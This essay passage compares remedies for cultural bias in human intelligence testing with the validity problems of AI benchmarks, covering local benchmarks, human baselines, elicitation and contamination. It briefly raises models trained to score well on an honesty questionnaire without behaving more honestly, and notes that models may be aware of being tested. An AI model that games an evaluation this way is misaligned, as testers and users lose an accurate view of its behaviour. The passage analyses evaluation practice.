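Even whether the reply is deceptive depends partly on custom. Where guests always praise the food, a host learns nothing from the praise and nobody has misled him. Whether the father forms a false belief depends on what he takes "lovely" to mean, and the tester needs to know that before calling the reply deceptive. An AI judge may be unreliable here. *TactfulToM* (2025) found that models were good at spotting a white lie when it openly contradicted the facts, but had trouble working out the kind motive behind it unless they could choose from a list.

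The reply works well for the tests that never ran, but less well for the speech. What the father wants still matters a great deal, and it may depend more on how soon the wedding is than on his country. The night before, he may only want reassurance. A month earlier, he could have rewritten the speech, and false praise would have deprived him of that chance.

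## Remedies tried in human testing, and how far they carry over to AI

To judge a model's answer about the wedding speech, a tester has to know what the people around the father mean by "lovely". Intelligence testers faced the same difficulty, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing something about the person who got it. Some wrote tests for one group only. Others compared people only with those of similar background, or taught people the material before testing them on it. Still others kept the existing tests but asked whether each use of a score was justified.

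### Tests written for one group

In 1972 the psychologist Robert Williams made a multiple-choice vocabulary test out of 100 words and phrases from Black American communities, such as "alley apple" and "boot". He gave it to 200 high school students in St. Louis, half of them Black and half white. The Black students got 87 right on average and the white students 51.

Williams succeeded in showing that differences in experience can produce differences in scores, and that a test maker who controls the content can reverse a gap. But the result doesn't show that his test measures intelligence. A quiz on Glasgow slang would favour Glaswegians over Londoners without showing that they are more intelligent. The result is also limited evidence about ordinary IQ tests. Williams picked words because one group knew them, whereas critics of an ordinary test still have to show that its questions favour one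 group.

The test would not have helped much in choosing among Black students either, since most of them knew nearly all the words. Binet would have dropped such easy items.

A study in Kenya went further than Williams by comparing children's local knowledge with their scores on ordinary tests. The National Research Council's *Minority Students in Special and Gifted Education* (2002) describes how the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of herbal medicines, including their sources and doses. The children's scores did not correlate with their scores on Raven's matrices, and correlated negatively with their scores on a vocabulary test.

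This comparison could help settle the dispute between Cole and Warne, and it favours Cole. But part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers found that families tended to emphasise either schooling or practical knowledge, depending on which they saw as important for a child's future. A child who spends her time learning about herbs has less time for school vocabulary. That explains the negative correlation with vocabulary better than the lack of correlation with Raven's test, which is supposed to depend little on school. Herbal medicine is also only one thing a clever Kenyan child might be good at.

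For AI, the counterpart is a benchmark written by and for the people who will use the model, such as the safety test for South-East Asia. A clinic in Lagos could write one from its own prescriptions and patients' questions. If every model did badly, the clinic would know not to rely on them, whether they reasoned poorly or their training just hadn't covered the local names for drugs. A developer who wanted to use the same score as a measure of reasoning would need to know which it was. The local benchmark is a good remedy as long as people read it as a test of local work.

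### Separate norms and human baselines

Another remedy keeps the same questions but changes who the test-taker is compared with. The Ortiz PVAT, an American test of how many words a child understands, has one set of norms for English speakers and another for children who are learning English. Suppose a girl who arrived from Peru two years ago understands fewer words than 95 per cent of English speakers her age, but more than 60 per cent of learners. Both comparisons are correct, and her teacher can learn from the first that she will struggle with the history textbook and from the second that her English is probably coming along well.

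People go wrong when they treat the second figure as a corrected measure of ability. Separate norms remove any gap between groups, whatever caused it, as did the rankings that the United States Employment Service used until 1991. If bad schools have held back one group's reasoning, the adjusted scores will hide the damage.

People who test models make a similar decision when they choose a human baseline, if they use one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 32.4 per cent compared the results with people's. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent on a set of legal questions. That is far above the average of 30 for members of the public, about the same as the 68 that law students get, and well below the 95 that solicitors get with their reference books. A charity that helps people who can't afford a lawyer might reasonably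 use the first comparison, and a law firm the last. None of these scores is the single human level, just as 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 was not an ordinary person's score.

Developers also do something closer to using separate norms when they compare a model only with others of its size. An engineer looking for an efficient way to train models needs that comparison, but it doesn't matter to a patient asking about an insulin dose.

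### Teaching during the test

In most reasoning tests, the examiner gives the questions in a fixed order and doesn't tell people how they are doing. In dynamic assessment, the examiner also teaches, in order to measure how well people learn instead of how much they already know. One method is to test, teach and test again. Another is to give hints one at a time and count how many a child needs.

Budoff, Corman and Gimon (1976), in *An Educational Test of Learning Potential Assessment with Spanish-Speaking Youth*, tried this with 54 children in New England. The children came from poor homes, and their IQ scores would have led many psychologists to class them as slow learners. They took Raven's matrices twice, with a 45-minute lesson in between. The researchers had noticed that children could work out one feature of the missing piece but often forgot it while looking for the next. In the lesson,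 they therefore had the children draw the piece one feature at a time before looking at the possible answers. The average score rose from 21.2 to 25.1.

In an earlier study by the same team, 188 Spanish-speaking children rose from the 25th percentile for their age to the 67th after the lesson. The children in the norm group had not had the lesson, so the higher percentile doesn't mean that the 188 were really above average. Taking a test twice also tends to raise scores, so the lesson may not account for the whole gain.

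It is more useful to ask whether the trained scores predict anything. The 54 children went on to take a seven-week course on electricity, experimenting with batteries, bulbs and wires. Budoff and colleagues then compared the earlier test scores with four measures of what each child had learned. The matrix score from after the lesson predicted one of the four, the questions about circuit diagrams. The matrix score from before the lesson, the wordless IQ score and the Spanish vocabulary score predicted none. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the group was small and the score predicted only one measure. In the earlier study, both wordless IQ and the trained scores had predicted achievement in numerical and nonverbal work.

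A larger study in Tanzania further supports the idea. According to the National Research Council, Sternberg and colleagues gave 358 schoolchildren intelligence tests, taught them relevant skills for five to ten minutes, and tested them again. The gains were small on average, but the children's ranking changed a lot, since scores before and after the lesson correlated only weakly. Random noise would not explain why the later scores better predicted how the children did on other mental tasks. A first test therefore seems to be a poor guide to what children who seldom take tests can do.

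Dynamic assessment has nevertheless remained marginal. Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, report that research on it has become less common, partly because teaching and feedback are hard to standardise. They also see little evidence about the consequences of using it. In a recent experiment they describe, *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, people solved analogies made of figures. Those who got feedback did better than those who didn't, and feedback from a person helped more than feedback from a computer. But scores obtained with feedback predicted academic performance no better than scores obtained without it.

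Results for early reading are somewhat better. Dynamic tests of sounding out words have improved predictions of how accurately children will later read, though sometimes by very little. They are especially useful for beginners, many of whom score too close to zero on an ordinary reading test for it to tell them apart.

AI testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can. They may add worked examples to the prompt, let the model keep notes or give it several attempts. Such help can change a score as much as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did, so testers need standard rules about how much to give, and need to report what they gave. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow a required answer format, and allowing retries, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

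The number of attempts makes a large difference by itself. If a model solves a task in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64 per cent in 20 attempts and 99.4 per cent in 100. The 5 per cent figure is the relevant one for a customer who will run the model once, while the 99.4 per cent figure is more relevant to whether criminals could use it to break into a bank's computers, because they can keep trying until something works. No single rule for elicitation suits both cases, so the tester has to decide first what the score is for.

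### Validating each use of a score

American regulations require schools to test children with disabilities using materials "validated for the specific purpose for which they are used", as *New Approaches to Assessment and Instruction* points out. This is a chapter of the National Research Council's *Placing Children in Special Education* (1982), to which Samuel Messick contributed. The panel behind the book had to explain why so many minority children and boys were in classes for pupils whom schools labelled "educable mentally retarded". It concluded that the injustice lay in placing children on the basis of invalid assessments, or in teaching them badly once they were there, and not in the numbers themselves. It therefore wanted assessors to show that a test identified a need that the school had some promising way to meet.

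In 2002 the Council's later committee judged each use of IQ tests separately. It advised against them in special education, largely because the scores did not help teachers choose a treatment. Poor readers with high and low IQs seemed to need the same help. The committee was undecided about using the tests to choose pupils for advanced classes, where predicting school success matters more. Frey and Niileksela favour the tests more. They cite an average correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school marks, from an analysis of 240 studies, and see a use for testing when, for example, a pupil has had few chances to learn. But they also judge each use separately, and accept that the scores should not determine how to teach a child.

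In California, federal judge Robert Peckham instead banned IQ testing of Black pupils for special education from 1986 until 1992. The ban had no effect on the disproportionate number of minority children in those classes. Teachers kept referring children, and schools placed them without the test. Peckham later explained that the case had mainly been about the harm of putting children into "dead-end" classes, which banning one test could not repair.

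AI researchers often start using a score for a purpose other than its original one. Sühr and colleagues trace this in how researchers describe benchmarks. The MMLU paper presented the benchmark as a measure of knowledge that a model picks up in training. The paper on its successor, MMLU-Pro, later described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", though their creators had never claimed this. MMLU's questions had not changed, and nobody had validated them as a measure of general intelligence.

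Bean and colleagues' review suggests that weak support for such claims is common. Twenty-nine experts read papers from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

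The researchers turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings and tried it on GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what you are measuring | It aims at reasoning, but doesn't separate it from reading comprehension |
| Measure only that | Slips in arithmetic can spoil a well-reasoned answer |
| Choose representative questions | Writers started from varied prompts and people checked the results; reworded versions would help |
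| Admit the limits of reused material | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | It needs secret questions; models did significantly worse on new, similar ones |
| Compare models statistically | It has many questions, and the makers ran each model several times |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not, though others did later |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The makers compare it with older sets of maths problems, but don't explain how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general |

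Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring how well a model does school maths, but they are more doubtful about using it as evidence of logical reasoning. These separate judgments are more useful than a single verdict on the benchmark.

A checklist records what a benchmark's makers did, so a benchmark could satisfy every item and still measure the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a check that psychologists have applied since the 1950s. Tests of the same quality should agree with one another, and agree less with tests of other qualities. The researchers gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models, grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

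Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since reasoning benchmarks often agreed as well with benchmarks of other abilities, such as knowledge, as they did with one another. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed better than benchmarks with the same subject, which is another example of method bias.

The most worrying case is BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias with questions about short scenes in which a stereotype may suggest the wrong answer. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. A capable model can apparently do well by reading the scene carefully. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

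These correlations can't settle what any benchmark measures. Two sound tests of bias may disagree because one concerns women and the other old people. Reasoning and knowledge may also be different abilities that correlate because larger models have more of both, just as many distinct human abilities correlate. The check is still a good way to find benchmarks that need a closer look, and it costs far less with models than with people.

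### What testers can do with a model

Budoff and colleagues tested each child on the matrices before and after a lesson, so the second score mixed the effect of the lesson with the effect of having seen the test before. An AI tester can start fresh copies of the model that remember nothing of the first attempt, teach one copy and not another, and repeat this a hundred times. Testers can also ask a model more questions than a child would sit through. Desai and colleagues used up to 1,000 from each of 56 benchmarks.

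Repeating a test makes it much easier to find out how far a score depends on wording, format or luck, but even removing nearly all of this noise doesn't settle the old question of what the test measures. Williams's students would probably have got similar scores if they had retaken the vocabulary test the next day, and it would still have been a test of vocabulary.

Testers can also change what a model has learned. Gonthier suspects that knowing the word "triangle" helps people solve matrices, but researchers cannot raise a child without exposure to triangles to test this. A developer could train two small models that differ only in whether they have seen triangles. This gives AI researchers a large advantage over Cattell, who could not separate familiarity with a test from the ability that upbringing had developed. However, such experiments are too expensive to repeat with the largest models,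 and results from small models may not hold for them.

If a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for the test questions, whereas no psychologist has a list of every picture a child has seen. But finding no exact copy doesn't rule out a close paraphrase, and outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models at all. Much like a psychologist in a foreign village, they have to guess from the answers what the test-taker has seen before. Looking inside the model may eventually help, though the attempts to detect unspoken awareness of a test were unreliable.

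A low score also does a model no injustice. Peckham was concerned with children who lost years of schooling, and a model that scores badly because of a clumsy prompt loses nothing comparable. The rival definitions of fairness mostly concern how to share out college places or jobs, so they offer little guidance on how to treat models. They still matter for the people who depend on the results. If a safety test overlooks insults that only Nigerians would recognise, the harm falls on Nigerian users.

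This also changes which mistakes testers should fear most. The serious error in testing a child is often a score that is too low, whereas a safety score that is too high may lead a company to release a harmful model. A low score can also be dangerous if the test was meant to show whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and the model failed only because the software discarded its notes. Practice and help before the test, which psychologists introduced to be fair to children, are worth keeping for models because they help protect other people.

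### What makes models harder to test

A 45-minute lesson could bring Budoff's children closer to those who already knew such puzzles, because hardly any child has spent years on matrices. It would not narrow the gap between a model that has practised on a million puzzles and one that has practised on ten. Testers could give every model the same enormous amount of practice before testing, so that earlier practice mattered less. That might fairly compare the models' skill at a known task, but not their ability to learn a new one.

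Training a model towards a test can also undo the test's validation. Suppose a questionnaire about honesty predicted how models behaved last year. A developer who trains the next model to answer it well may improve the answers without improving the behaviour. Testers should therefore expect to recheck the link between score and behaviour for each important release. A good local benchmark may likewise stop being informative once developers train on it.

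The remaining difficulty is that models differ from people more than people differ from one another. AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its makers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. That is sensible for teenagers, because most who can do the hard part have already learned to multiply large numbers. Bean and colleagues warn that models may struggle with larger numbers, so a good AIME score would not show that they could solve the same problems with less convenient numbers. The bar exam relies on a similar shortcut.

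A Parisian and a Kpelle farmer have similar brains and memory limits, and both developed through childhood, so psychologists had some reason to hope that better test material would allow a fair comparison of their reasoning. There is much less reason to hope for this with a person and a model. Separate norms would not help, since they don't show whether a score means the same thing in both. Validating a test for each use carries over best, because it doesn't require the two to be alike. For example, a hospital can have a model and a nurse write the same fifty discharge letters and ask doctors to mark them without knowing who wrote which. The doctors should read the worst letters as closely as the average ones, since a model that writes well may still invent an allergy.
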